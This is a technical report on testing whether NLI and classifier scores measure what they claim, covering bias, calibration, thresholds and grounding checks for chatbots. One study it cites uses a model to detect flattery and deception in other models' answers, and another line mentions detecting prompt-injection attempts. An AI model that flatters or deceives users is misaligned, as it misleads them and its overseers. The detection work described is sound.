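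Contrast pairs provide unusually direct evidence because the tester knows what changed between the two texts. But people write pairs only for the confounders they have already thought of. A model could pass every test for anger and still give higher anger scores to messages from tenants who write in full sentences.

### Predicting an outcome

The association can also check whether messages with high scores later led to emergency repairs. Practitioners like this evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a text. Li and colleagues add a stricter test, incremental validity, which requires the score to improve predictions based on simpler measures. The urgency score fails this test if anger, length and topic predict emergency repairs equally well without it.

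The other tests are largely unnecessary if the association only wants prediction, because a score that predicts what it cares about is useful whatever the score measures. Nath and colleagues also predicted which residents would return to prison within three years. Information from before the residents' arrival gave an AUC only slightly above 0.5, and adding features of their messages raised it to between 0.70 and 0.72. Those features were BERT embeddings with 768 unnamed dimensions, and the prediction did not require names for them. The researchers used the four zero-shot labels only to interpret the residents' behaviour, so the recidivism result is no evidence that the labels measure the properties they are named after.

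The objection is weaker once people act on the score's name or circumstances change. An anger score might predict emergency repairs well until the association introduces an online form that encourages polite language. The records can also make an anger score look like an excellent measure of urgency if staff have always visited angry tenants first, because angry messages will then have led to more emergency visits.

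### Equal behaviour across groups

A score can track a property well on average and still fail for some people. Tenants who write in a second language may describe emergencies in plainer words, so the association should compare messages that the coordinators considered equally urgent and see whether the scores differ by group. It should choose the comparison carefully, because it is often unclear what a measure of bias captures. Replacing "John" with "Mohammed" in a message tests the effect of a name but not of a dialect. *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, by van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, applies ideas from psychometrics to this problem.

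The most encouraging evidence for NLI-based models comes from *On Measurement Validity and Language Models* by Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2025). They tested whether models learn the language of particular social groups instead of the intended concept, comparing three types of model across nine types of group in four datasets. All three picked up biases, but the effects were small. Training the NLI-based model on biased data lowered its average macro F1 by 0.4 percent and raised its probability of error on groups absent from the training data by 0.8 percent. The researchers attribute this robustness to the instructions such models receive with the text, which in an NLI model are given as the hypothesis.

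However, these models were not zero-shot, because Laurer and colleagues had fine-tuned them on labelled examples of each task. The models had therefore learned the concept from human decisions as well as from its description. The models in a related study, which Laurer summarises in *My PhD*, were also fine-tuned on labelled examples. They were trained on 674 or 1,674 texts in one or two languages and identified parties' stances on immigration in eight other languages.

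A study that Pita describes suggests that this training matters. Ashwin and colleagues had four text-generating models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 codes that sociologists had developed. For ten of the codes, the models' errors depended on who was speaking. On low educational ambition, for example, the errors differed between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and parents of daughters. These differences were large enough to reverse the apparent relationships. A model trained on the sociologists' own coding had biased errors on only one code. Entailment classifiers differ from text-generating models, but both apply descriptions of concepts to people whom their training data may represent poorly. The housing association is in the same position, and it would need ratings for enough messages from each group of tenants to find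 out whether its score's errors differ between groups.

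## Whether the scores can be read as probabilities

A score of 0.7 for "This text is harmful" looks like a probability, but it could mean at least three different things:

| Reading of 0.7 | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| The text is fairly harmful | Human ratings of how severe the harm is |
| 70 percent of people would call the text harmful | The share of raters who do |
| The label "harmful" has a 70 percent chance of being right | How often the label is right among texts that score about 0.7 |

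Under the first reading, the score is a degree rather than a probability. A mild insult may be certain to count as harmful but be only slightly harmful, so it should get a high probability and a low degree. The three NLI labels contain no direct information about severity.

The third reading requires a rule for when the label is right. Suppose seven out of ten raters call each of 100 comments harmful. If the majority decides, all 100 comments are harmful and the ideal score is 1. If one randomly chosen rater decides, the ideal score is 0.7. A model that gives every comment 0.7 is perfectly calibrated by the second rule, but its scores are 30 percentage points too low by the first, so a developer has to choose the rule before testing calibration.

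Even when a randomly chosen rater decides each label, you can't tell from a calibrated score how many people would agree that a particular text has the property. Suppose 100 comments score 0.7, and everyone calls 70 of them harmful while nobody calls the other 30 harmful. The score is calibrated, but the raters don't split 70 to 30 on any of the comments.

### Measures of calibration

The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups texts with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share of its texts that are harmful:

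ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all texts) × |average score − share harmful|

Here is an invented example with 50 texts:

| Score | Texts | Harmful texts | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The groups are the same size, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, 0.12. Many studies calculate ECE from the probability of the model's top answer instead of the score for "harmful". That combines errors on flagged and unflagged texts, which a filter's operator usually wants to see separately.

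The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. A text with a score of 0.7 has a squared difference of 0.09 if it is harmful and 0.49 if it is not. The model in the example has a Brier score of 0.234. A model that gave every text 0.42, the overall share of harmful texts, would have a perfect ECE of 0, although it couldn't distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. Its Brier score would be 0.244, so by that measure the two models are almost equally poor.

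Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct overconfident scores. It divides all the logits by a number T before the softmax, and the developer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled texts. A T above 1 makes scores less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. With the logits used earlier for "This text is harmful" (1 for entailment, 3 for neutral and −1 for contradiction), a T of 2 raises the three-class score from 0.12 to 0.24 and lowers the no-neutral score from 0.88 to 0.73.

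Temperature scaling can't move a two-outcome score across 0.5, so the lunch menu that got a no-neutral score of 0.88 would stay above 0.5 at any temperature. Correcting that score requires a method that can also shift scores, such as Platt scaling, which adds a constant to the rescaled logit.

### The error that chance alone produces

Even a perfectly calibrated model would rarely have an ECE of 0 on 50 texts. If each of ten texts has a 70 percent chance of being harmful, the chance that exactly seven are harmful is only 27 percent, and the average gap between the harmful share and 70 percent is 0.11. Over the five groups in the example, a perfectly calibrated model with the same scores would have an average ECE of about 0.10, which is called the null ECE. The observed 0.12 is only 1.2 times as large, so it is hardly evidence of miscalibration. With 500 texts and the same shares, the ECE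 would still be 0.12, but the null ECE would be about 0.03, and the miscalibration would be clear.

*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the null ECE by drawing random outcomes 200 times, using the model's confidence values as the probabilities, and averaging the resulting ECEs. It then reports the ratio of the observed ECE to the null ECE, which averages 1 for a perfectly calibrated model but can reach about 1.5 by chance. In tests with 500 items, the null ECE ranged from 0.002 to 0.049, depending on how spread out the probabilities were. An ECE of 0.04 would be unremarkable for one question but twenty times the null ECE for another.

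### Evidence on entailment models

Few published studies seem to measure the calibration of NLI cross-encoders used zero-shot. Aarab reports F1, accuracy, precision and recall, but none of these shows whether predictions with a score of 0.7 are correct 70 percent of the time.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary NLI pairs. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, tested two models trained on MNLI with ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 premise-hypothesis pairs that each have labels from 100 people. They measured how well the models' confidence matched the chance that a randomly chosen annotator would agree with the model's answer. The table gives the ECE in percent:

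| Correction | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-v3-base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Temperature fitted to all annotators' labels | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Temperature fitted to one random annotator's label per pair | 2.82 | 3.20 |

Without correction, both models were severely overconfident. Fitting the temperature to majority labels removed much of the error but left both models overconfident, because a 60–40 split and a unanimous vote produce the same majority label. Tao and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which annotators disagreed about one group of points. There, temperature scaling appeared to work when checked against majority labels, reducing the ECE from 3.25 to 1.11 percent, but it raised the ECE against individual annotators' labels from 6.26 to 9.64 percent.

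The last row shows that a project with a small budget can fit the temperature with one label per text, provided the labels come from randomly chosen annotators and nobody replaces them with a consensus.

ChaosNLI contains many ambiguous pairs, so the errors are probably smaller on ordinary ones. The test also used conventional hypotheses rather than statements such as "This text is harmful". The results are good reason to distrust NLI models' raw probabilities, but a temperature fitted on ChaosNLI may not suit a harm filter.

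In a small zero-shot example in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), an mDeBERTa model scored 18 messages against the hypothesis that a message contains several requests. All the scores lay between 0.66 and 0.96, so a threshold of 0.5 could not separate the messages. The paper reports 0 percent accuracy for this model and 94.4 percent for a smaller model with lower scores, and concludes that weaker confidence leads to better calibration. But if the threshold was 0.5, an accuracy of 0 percent means that none of the messages contained several requests, so any model with low scores would have done well.

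### TypedBench and typed decision models

There is more evidence on typed decision models, also called System One models, which return probabilities over user-defined answers without generating text. Their developers advertise these probabilities as calibrated. These models are designed and trained differently from entailment models, so their results show what can go wrong with such scores but not how often it happens with entailment models.

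Sharma and colleagues built TypedBench from seven programs that generate texts and compute the correct answers from stated rules. One program writes customer support tickets. A ticket's priority starts at 0 if the customer only asks a question, 1 if they request something, or 2 if they are blocked or money is at stake. The rule adds a point if the customer is angry and another if they have a gold or enterprise account, up to a maximum of 4. An angry enterprise customer who wants to change an email address therefore gets priority 3. Because a rule fixes each answer, annotators can't disagree about it, and newly generated texts can't have appeared in a model's training data. However, the texts follow templates and are less varied than real messages.

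Facebook's *bart-large-mnli* served as one of the baselines. Its accuracy on the main questions was:

| Question | *bart-large-mnli* | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which department should handle the ticket? | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Is the customer angry? | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| What priority does the ticket have? | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Is the email a phishing attempt? | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| What kind of attack is it? | 0.50 | 0.49 |
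| How urgent does the email claim to be? | 0.81 | 0.30 |

Sharma and colleagues give no calibration results for this model, and their accuracy figures cover only one template. The model did well on departments and urgency, where simple word-matching rules were also almost perfect. Its accuracy on anger is exactly what it would get by calling every customer angry. The wording of the hypotheses partly explains the errors. They all began "This text is about". For yes-or-no questions, the whole question came next, followed by "yes" or "no", which made an odd sentence. For priority, the hypotheses apparently contained only the description of each level, not the full rule.

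They did measure calibration for six typed decision models: the hosted model Jev from the company TypeSafe AI, two versions of a small encoder called Laya, and three sizes of a text-generating model adapted for this purpose, called Kev. These are the results for ticket priority:

| Model | Median accuracy (range over wordings) | ECE / null ECE | Best temperature | Cost using top answer | Cost using probabilities |
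|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.87 (0.71–0.95) | 2.2 | 0.66 | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Laya, English | 0.34 (0.22–0.37) | 3.3 | 5.04 | 12,740 | 11,840 |
| Laya, typed decisions | 0.38 (0.35–0.41) | 1.3 | 0.97 | 11,924 | 10,802 |
| Kev, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.28 (0.24–0.36) | 2.7 | 0.67 | 13,580 | 9,860 |
| Kev, 4 billion | 0.45 (0.38–0.53) | 2.8 | 0.50 | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Kev, 9 billion | 0.57 (0.48–0.66) | 2.8 | 0.78 | 4,780 | 7,960 |

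Paraphrasing the rule changed Jev's accuracy by 24 points, more than for any other typed decision model. Deliberately misleading wordings lowered it further.

The direction of miscalibration also varied. Jev and the Kev models were underconfident on priority, while the English version of Laya was extremely overconfident. But it was underconfident when naming the kind of phishing attack, and Jev was overconfident on a question about the intent behind messages to a chatbot. So a company would need a separate correction for each question.

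Another test removed the customer's account type from the tickets, which left two priority levels equally plausible. A calibrated model should have divided its probability between them, but Jev still gave its top answer an average score of 0.89.

The last two columns of the table show the penalty per 10,000 decisions when setting the priority one level too low adds 2 points and setting it one level too high adds 1. Software can use the model's top answer, or it can use the probabilities to choose the answer with the lowest expected penalty. The second method is best if the probabilities are right, but it doubled Jev's penalty. Suppose Jev gives 60 percent to level 2 and 40 percent to level 3. The expected penalty is then 0.8 for level 2 and 0.6 for level 3, so the software chooses level 3. If Jev is underconfident and level 2 is correct 90 percent of the time, the true expected penalties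 are 0.2 for level 2 and 0.9 for level 3. For most of the tickets that the software moved, the top answer had already been right.

With phishing, a missed attack carried a penalty of 20 and a false alarm a penalty of 1, so the software should flag any email whose probability of being phishing is above 1/21, or 4.8 percent. Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a higher probability than that, and the software flagged 498 of 500 emails. The same rule greatly reduced the weaker models' total penalties. For the 4-billion-parameter Kev, the total fell from 40,920 to 4,860, the same as if the software had flagged every email without using a model.

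Other studies of Jev show how much the result depends on the data. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, tested the same version on 37 public datasets. When it chose one answer from a list, its ECE was only 0.028 over 279,925 answers, and it was slightly overconfident on most datasets. It did much worse when it judged many labels, such as 28 emotions, separately for the same text. On average it gave each label a probability of 21 percent, but only 4 percent of the labels applied. Deußer and colleagues explain that Jev answers each question separately, so it cannot take into account that a comment usually expresses only one or two emotions. A filter that scores many harms independently might have the same problem.

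Combining datasets can also hide errors. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used Jev to detect failures such as flattery and deception in other models' answers. The ECE was 0.047 over all benchmarks combined, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168, compared with a null ECE of 0.074. Jev's probabilities were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and these errors partly cancelled out in the combined figure, which doesn't help a user who has only one task.

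None of these tests used the share of raters who chose a label as the target. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) did, with a typed decision model and 142,658 online comments. When the model gave "toxic" a probability of about 0.97, on average only 49 percent of raters had called the comment toxic. The sample contained an unusually large share of disputed comments, but the ECE was even higher on a random sample (0.33, compared with 0.25 overall).

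The model's uncertainty also had almost no correlation (−0.04) with disagreement among the raters. Yadav found a better signal by asking six narrower questions, about threats, insults and so on, and averaging the uncertainty of the answers. This average correlated with disagreement at 0.60, though its advantage was much smaller on a subset of 435 comments. The method was unnecessary for specialised toxicity models, because their uncertainty already followed disagreement better.

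### The effect of a fixed list of labels

Software often makes a text-generating model choose from a fixed list of labels by comparing only the probabilities of the label words. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, argue that this inflates the model's confidence because it discards the probability of related words. Suppose the model's probabilities for the next word are 8 percent for "joy", 6 percent for "melancholy" and 2 percent for "sadness". If the only labels are "joy" and "sadness", "joy" scores 0.8. If "melancholy" counted towards "sadness", "joy" would score 0.5. Discarding synonyms of "joy" would have the opposite effect, so confidence is inflated only when the discarded words favour the other labels.

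Badhe and colleagues' remedy takes the 50 most probable words and adds each word's probability to the labels it closely resembles. For Qwen-3-1.7B, a small language model, this reduced the ECE from 0.574 to 0.069 on emotions in Reddit comments and from 0.482 to 0.108 on disputed comments about toxicity. Results for Phi-4-mini, the other model they tested, were similar. The Brier scores improved much less, from 0.842 to 0.591 on emotions and from 0.571 to 0.517 on toxicity. They didn't compare their method with temperature scaling, which also makes overconfident scores less extreme, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with synonyms.

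How much probability is lost also depends on the prompt. Deußer and colleagues gave each answer a code such as A or B and told two larger models to reply only with the code. The models put a median of at least 99.7 percent of their probability on valid codes, so almost none was discarded. Discarded probability therefore can't explain why one of them, Gemma-4-E4B, was badly overconfident when it had to choose from a list, with an average confidence of 94 percent and an accuracy of 73 percent.

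Entailment models may have a related problem, even though they don't spread probability over a vocabulary. This is inferred from the formulas, not measured. The rival-label score discards the neutral and contradiction logits and every label that isn't on the list. With the logits used earlier, "This text is harmful" has a three-class score of 0.12, but its rival-label score is 0.95 if its one rival fits badly. The 0.95 could at best be the probability that "harmful" is right, given that exactly one of the two labels is right. A developer could measure the effect by calculating the ECE of all three formulas on the same labelled texts.

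### Choosing a threshold

If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two possible errors:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

For calibrated scores, the right threshold is 0.5 only if both errors are equally bad. If missing a harmful answer is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 0.1. For uncalibrated scores, 0.5 may be the wrong threshold even when the errors are equally bad, because a no-neutral score of 0.5 means only that the entailment and contradiction logits are equal. In the example with 50 texts, half of the texts that scored 0.7 were harmful, so a developer who wanted to flag only texts more likely harmful than not would need a threshold above 0.7.

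The alternative is to choose the threshold that gives the best results on labelled texts, which requires only that the scores rank the texts well. *The Insight-Inference Loop* (2025) proposes this method for social scientists who use NLI models to detect statements in text, and demonstrates it on tweets from the 2020 US presidential campaign. It tunes the threshold with a few labels and draws on active learning, in which an algorithm selects the texts whose labels would be most informative. When tuning a threshold, these are often the texts that score close to its current value. Chausson and Ross (2024), in *Detecting Statements in Text*, likewise describe their classes as sets of claims, score texts against the claims with an NLI model, and use a minimal sample of labelled texts to improve the results.

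Selecting texts this way helps when the property is rare. If 2 percent of texts are harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain about two harmful ones, too few to set a threshold. But a deliberately selected sample doesn't show how common harmful texts are, so a developer who also wants calibrated probabilities has to weight the labels to match normal traffic.

Results for Jev suggest how much tuning the threshold can help. Deußer and colleagues chose thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples and applied them to new texts. On unfair clauses in terms of service, F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.75. On the 28 emotions, the average F1 rose from 0.24 to 0.35, and the median chosen threshold was 0.86. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev detected only half of the attempts to inject hidden instructions into prompts, although it ranked attacks above harmless prompts almost perfectly.

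Choosing a threshold from a very small sample is riskier. Guo and colleagues found that using ten labels to choose it raised the median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79 across all their benchmarks. But on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, a threshold of 0.5 was already as good as a tuned one, and choosing a new one from ten labels lowered F1 by 0.025.

Tuning the threshold also can't fix a poor ranking. When Deußer and colleagues used Jev to find void clauses in German consumer contracts, 0.5 was already the best threshold on the labelled sample, and F1 stayed at 0.20. Too many valid clauses scored as high as the void ones for any threshold to separate them.

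## Scoring grounding

Suppose a ferry company's chatbot answers passengers' questions from the company's documents. An answer is grounded if those documents support it. To check the answer "The last ferry leaves at 22:30", an entailment model can take the timetable as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. Both are about ferries, so the task matches the model's training and needs no template. Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025) point out in *From RAG to Reality* that the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral match a fact-checker's verdicts of supported, refuted and unverifiable.

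A developer used to zero-shot classification might instead give the model only the answer, with the hypothesis "This text is grounded". The score then can't measure grounding, because it would be the same whether the timetable listed 22:30 or 21:00. At best it would reflect features that often accompany grounded answers, such as citations and exact figures, but invented answers can have these too. Putting both the timetable and the answer into the premise supplies the evidence, but not in the format the models were trained on. NLI models in Aarab's benchmark did about as well as guessing when they received articles and summaries that way.

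### Grounded, true and relevant

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the website of a benchmark that combines 11 datasets, defines the task as checking whether a context logically supports a statement. Whether the statement is true is a separate question. Imagine that the company has moved its last ferry from 22:30 to 21:00, but the chatbot still uses the old timetable, which also mentions that the ferries carry cars. A passenger asks when the last ferry leaves:

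| Answer | Grounded in the old timetable | True | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The last ferry leaves at 22:30." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The last ferry leaves at 21:00." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The ferries carry cars." | Yes | Yes | No |

The old timetable entails the first answer, so a good entailment model scores it near 1, even though a passenger who relies on it will miss the boat. The second answer would have got the passenger home, but it scores near 0. Both scores are correct, because the model measures only whether the claim follows from the source. The company has to check separately that its documents are correct.

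The third answer shows why grounding isn't enough even when the documents are correct. A chatbot could get a perfect grounding score by copying random sentences from the documents. The FACTS Grounding benchmark therefore tests whether an answer addresses the request before testing whether the document supports it, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The benchmark's prompts, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), also restrict the chatbot to the given document, so adding even a true fact from memory breaks the rules.

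A model that judges truth well can still judge grounding poorly. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six models separately on invented facts and on conflicts with a supplied source. Of the six, gpt-6-luna had the highest balanced accuracy on invented facts (82.7 percent) and the lowest on conflicts with the source (64.0 percent). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct verdicts on items with the error and the share on items without it, so guessing scores 50 percent. The two tasks used different datasets, which may explain part of the difference.

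### Splitting the answer into claims

A timetable may support only half of a sentence such as "The last ferry leaves at 22:30 and dogs travel free," so no single verdict fits the whole sentence. *Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes reports with citations, therefore checks atomic claims, each containing one piece of information. Without this step, checkers can accept a whole multi-part statement on partial evidence, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports as a recurring error.

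But splitting can remove context that a claim needs. "It runs only in summer" can't be checked without knowing what "it" is. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and had a language model read each statement alone. They discarded about 42 percent of the examples, including "This is not considered overpopulation," because the model labelled the statements ambiguous or unverifiable. Software can replace such pronouns with names before checking. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) also tests a second pass, in which the model checks each fact again with the full claim as context. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating every fragment as a factual claim penalises harmless text, because answers also contain examples and hypotheticals that no source would support.

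Whether splitting improves accuracy depends on the rest of the system. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that it helped when each part had its own matching evidence and a reliable label, and otherwise could make no difference to accuracy or reduce it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared checking whole summaries with checking their claims one by one. Splitting raised the average balanced accuracy of AlignScore-large (355 million parameters) from 58.3 to 65.2 percent, but lowered that of Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) from 73.5 to 71.2 percent. Larger checkers may be able to check several facts at once, though some of the smaller ones didn't benefit from splitting either.

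### Finding the evidence and combining the scores

To score a claim, the software retrieves passages from the source or splits the whole source into chunks, scores how strongly each one entails the claim, and usually keeps the highest score. If retrieval misses the relevant passage, a well-supported claim looks invented. *VeriTrail* (2025) gives chunk sizes of about 350 tokens for AlignScore and about 32,000 for Bespoke-MiniCheck.

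Small chunks can separate facts that support a claim only when combined. If one page states that the Norholm ferry is Route 4, and another states that Route 4 does not run on Sundays, neither page entails "The Norholm ferry does not run on Sundays." Even if the software finds and joins both pages, as in Schuster and colleagues' method, the model still has to combine the two facts. But *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) notes that NLI models typically learn from single-sentence premises.

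Taking the maximum causes the opposite error. As in a harm filter, more chunks make a false match more likely, but here a false match raises an unsupported claim's score and lets it pass.

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared the two effects by running Bespoke-MiniCheck on long documents, first whole and then in 500-token chunks. With chunks, the model accepted claims 6 percent less often on average, so the loss of scattered support had a larger effect than the inflation. The loss was greatest when the claim's wording came from several chunks. In those cases, more than 10 percent of verdicts changed from "supported" to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets, while fewer than 5 percent changed the other way. Inflation could still be the larger effect when software searches thousands of passages instead of a single document.

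Godbole and Jia also found that purpose-built checkers and GPT-4 still use word overlap as a shortcut. When a summary or long answer copied heavily from its source but contained an unsupported detail, the checkers detected the error only about half the time. They also rejected many supported claims that used different words from the source. A chatbot that copies a timetable entry and gets one digit wrong may therefore pass more easily than one that paraphrases the entry correctly.

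An answer is fully grounded only if all its claims are, so a checker's errors on individual claims accumulate. A checker that accepts 90 percent of supported claims would pass a fully supported ten-claim answer only 35 percent of the time if its errors were independent. Errors from accepting unsupported claims accumulate too. On one set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points and the share of summaries containing any by up to 29.8 points.

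### Disagreement about support

Whether a text supports a claim can depend on outside knowledge. A timetable that lists a departure at 22:30 supports the claim "There is a ferry after dark" in most places, but not in northern Norway in June, when it is still light at that hour. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a reader must know that "Red Devils" and "United" both refer to Manchester United to accept the claim. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) notes that annotation guidelines often don't specify how much common sense or outside knowledge annotators may use.

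Seo and colleagues estimated how common such cases are. They started with 1,749 benchmark examples and used language models to select 344 whose official labels looked doubtful. Two people then examined each one, and at first they agreed on only 52.4 percent. After a second round, the researchers classified 159 as ambiguous and 117 as mislabelled, together 16 percent of the full collection. The most common cause of ambiguity was incomplete or indirect information in the document. Other causes were vague wording, background knowledge and rounding.

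Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the checkers. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine. On the ambiguous examples alone, MiniCheck had the highest score, while OpenAI's much larger o1 scored lower than a small Llama model. Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks follow different conventions for such cases. The selection method probably contributed too, because for each ambiguous example, at least one large language model had disagreed with the official label, and similar models are likely to do the same.

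*FaithBench* (2024), a set of summaries by ten language models, has separate labels for borderline cases. Annotators could mark an addition as "benign" if it was absent from the article but supported by world knowledge, or as "questionable" if they were unsure. They often disagreed about when to use these labels. Tamber and colleagues' language model judge, which had to choose between "consistent" and "inconsistent", accepted 50 of the 84 benign summaries.

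OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0 percent on *FaithBench* when it was also given nine other summaries of the same article with the annotators' comments, compared with at most 68.8 percent without them. The test doesn't show whether the comments helped by conveying the annotators' standard of support or simply by indicating where summaries of that article tend to go wrong.

### From general models to purpose-trained checkers

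Laban and colleagues' *SummaC* (2021) used general NLI models. *TRUE* (2022) re-evaluated NLI and other methods on a common collection of datasets. Later developers trained models specifically to check grounding. *AlignScore* (2023) learned from several tasks that involve comparing the meaning of two texts, and it scored larger chunks of text. Because labelled examples of unsupported claims were scarce, *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to write them.

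Further training can make a large difference. Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPASSAGE*, used language models to extract facts such as hearing dates from Canadian refugee decisions, along with a supporting passage for each fact. They then tested how well different checkers detected facts that the passage did not support:

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on general NLI data | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
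| HHEM 2.1, a hallucination detector from the company Vectara | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| The same DeBERTa after further training | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The further training used about 40,000 labels from GPT-4.1 and 500 from a human expert, who wrote them in two hours. The general model probably did so badly partly because the hypotheses were fragments such as "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17" rather than sentences. The trained model also had an advantage because it was trained on the same few types of fact that appeared in the test.

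A developer's own test shows a similar contrast on ordinary chatbot answers. The Hugging Face model card *attest-grounding-large*, by Metry63, reports results on 500 examples from RAGTruth, a dataset of answers and summaries in which people marked unsupported content. A general NLI model had an accuracy of 0.60, the same model had 0.81 after fine-tuning, and Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge had 0.78. The general model caught 92 percent of the errors, but only 49 percent of its flags were correct. In Barrow and colleagues' test, by contrast, the general model missed 79 percent of the errors. A developer therefore can't predict whether a model that hasn't been fine-tuned will flag too much or too little.

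Fine-tuned models also did best at SciHal 2025, a competition on checking a research assistant's claims against scientific abstracts. The winning system, described in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025), combined three fine-tuned NLI models and reached an F1 of 0.60. GPT-4o scored 0.43 with only a prompt. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.49, or 0.44 when the prompt told it to split the claims first.

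Schopf and colleagues found that some annotators accepted a claim only if the abstract stated it outright, while others also accepted what it implied. The prompted models applied the written definitions strictly, so they rejected claims over minor details that the annotators had let pass. The fine-tuned models could learn the annotators' habits, so part of their advantage may come from predicting these particular annotators rather than from judging support better.

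Even after fine-tuning, a model can make the more dangerous error of accepting unverifiable claims as supported. Galimzianova and colleagues' model, which came fourth, did so for 29 of 89 such claims in a development test.

### Results on real errors and current benchmarks

Many of the errors in test sets are artificial. The SciHal organisers had a language model alter 75 percent of the claims, and the prompts in *PrefixNLI* (2025) include an instruction to misrepresent a minor detail such as a date or a count. Artificial errors take little effort to produce, but they may be easier to detect than the ones chatbots make by themselves.

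*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) shows that NLI-based scoring can catch mismatched answers reliably and still fail on plausible false ones. Sinha first created errors by pairing documents with answers to other questions. A combination of NLI, embedding and word-similarity scores caught 96 percent of these errors without a false alarm. On HaluEval, which contains plausible false answers written by ChatGPT, an NLI score with a threshold that caught 94 percent of the errors also flagged every correct answer. Two NLI models together still flagged 57 percent of the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini flagged only 7 percent, but it caught just 67 percent of the errors, so comparing false alarms alone overstates its advantage.

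Sinha concludes that methods based on embeddings or NLI can't detect plausible errors because these methods measure similarity of meaning. This conclusion is too broad for NLI, since fine-tuned NLI models did well in Barrow and colleagues' test and on RAGTruth. Also, ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's errors on request rather than making them spontaneously.

Tamber and colleagues used errors that models had made while summarising. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for whole summaries:

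| Checker | Summaries by older models | RAGTruth summaries | *FaithBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| MiniCheck (355 million parameters) | 74.2 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion) | 79.9 | 79.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 82.6 | 65.9 |

The older models were small systems trained to summarise, and the other two columns contain summaries by chatbots such as GPT-4 and Llama. The two small checkers lost much of their accuracy on the chatbots' summaries, while the larger ones mostly kept theirs on RAGTruth. *FaithBench* exaggerates the decline because it selects articles on which existing detectors disagreed.

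By November 2026, typed decision models held the top five places on LLM-AggreFact. The best, nimble-v4-max, had an average balanced accuracy of 79.5 percent across the benchmark's datasets. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report the same figure for their own commercial system, which combines three models. The leading systems' accuracy varies widely between datasets, with scores of about 60 percent on answers to experts' questions and about 90 percent on steps in a chain of reasoning.

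GauntletScore ties with nimble-v4-max only because of one set of news summaries, on which GauntletScore scores 76.5 percent and nimble-v4-max 67.6. Without that set, nimble-v4-max would lead 80.6 to 79.8. The set has only 57 unsupported summaries, of which GauntletScore identified 33, and the set's labels are doubtful. In Seo and colleagues' sample from the same source, 47 examples were labeled "unsupported" before the review and only 21 after it.

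Checkers with equal accuracy can also make opposite errors. On 2,675 RAGTruth responses, of which 943 contained unsupported content, Liu and colleagues found a balanced accuracy of 82.7 percent for both Perplexity's decision model and gpt-6-sol, a text-generating model. Perplexity's model missed about 297 of the 943 and wrongly flagged about 55 other responses. gpt-6-sol missed only about 56 but wrongly flagged about 499. Estimating the rate of unsupported content from these flags would give 26 percent with Perplexity's model and 52 percent with gpt-6-sol, when the true rate was 35 percent.

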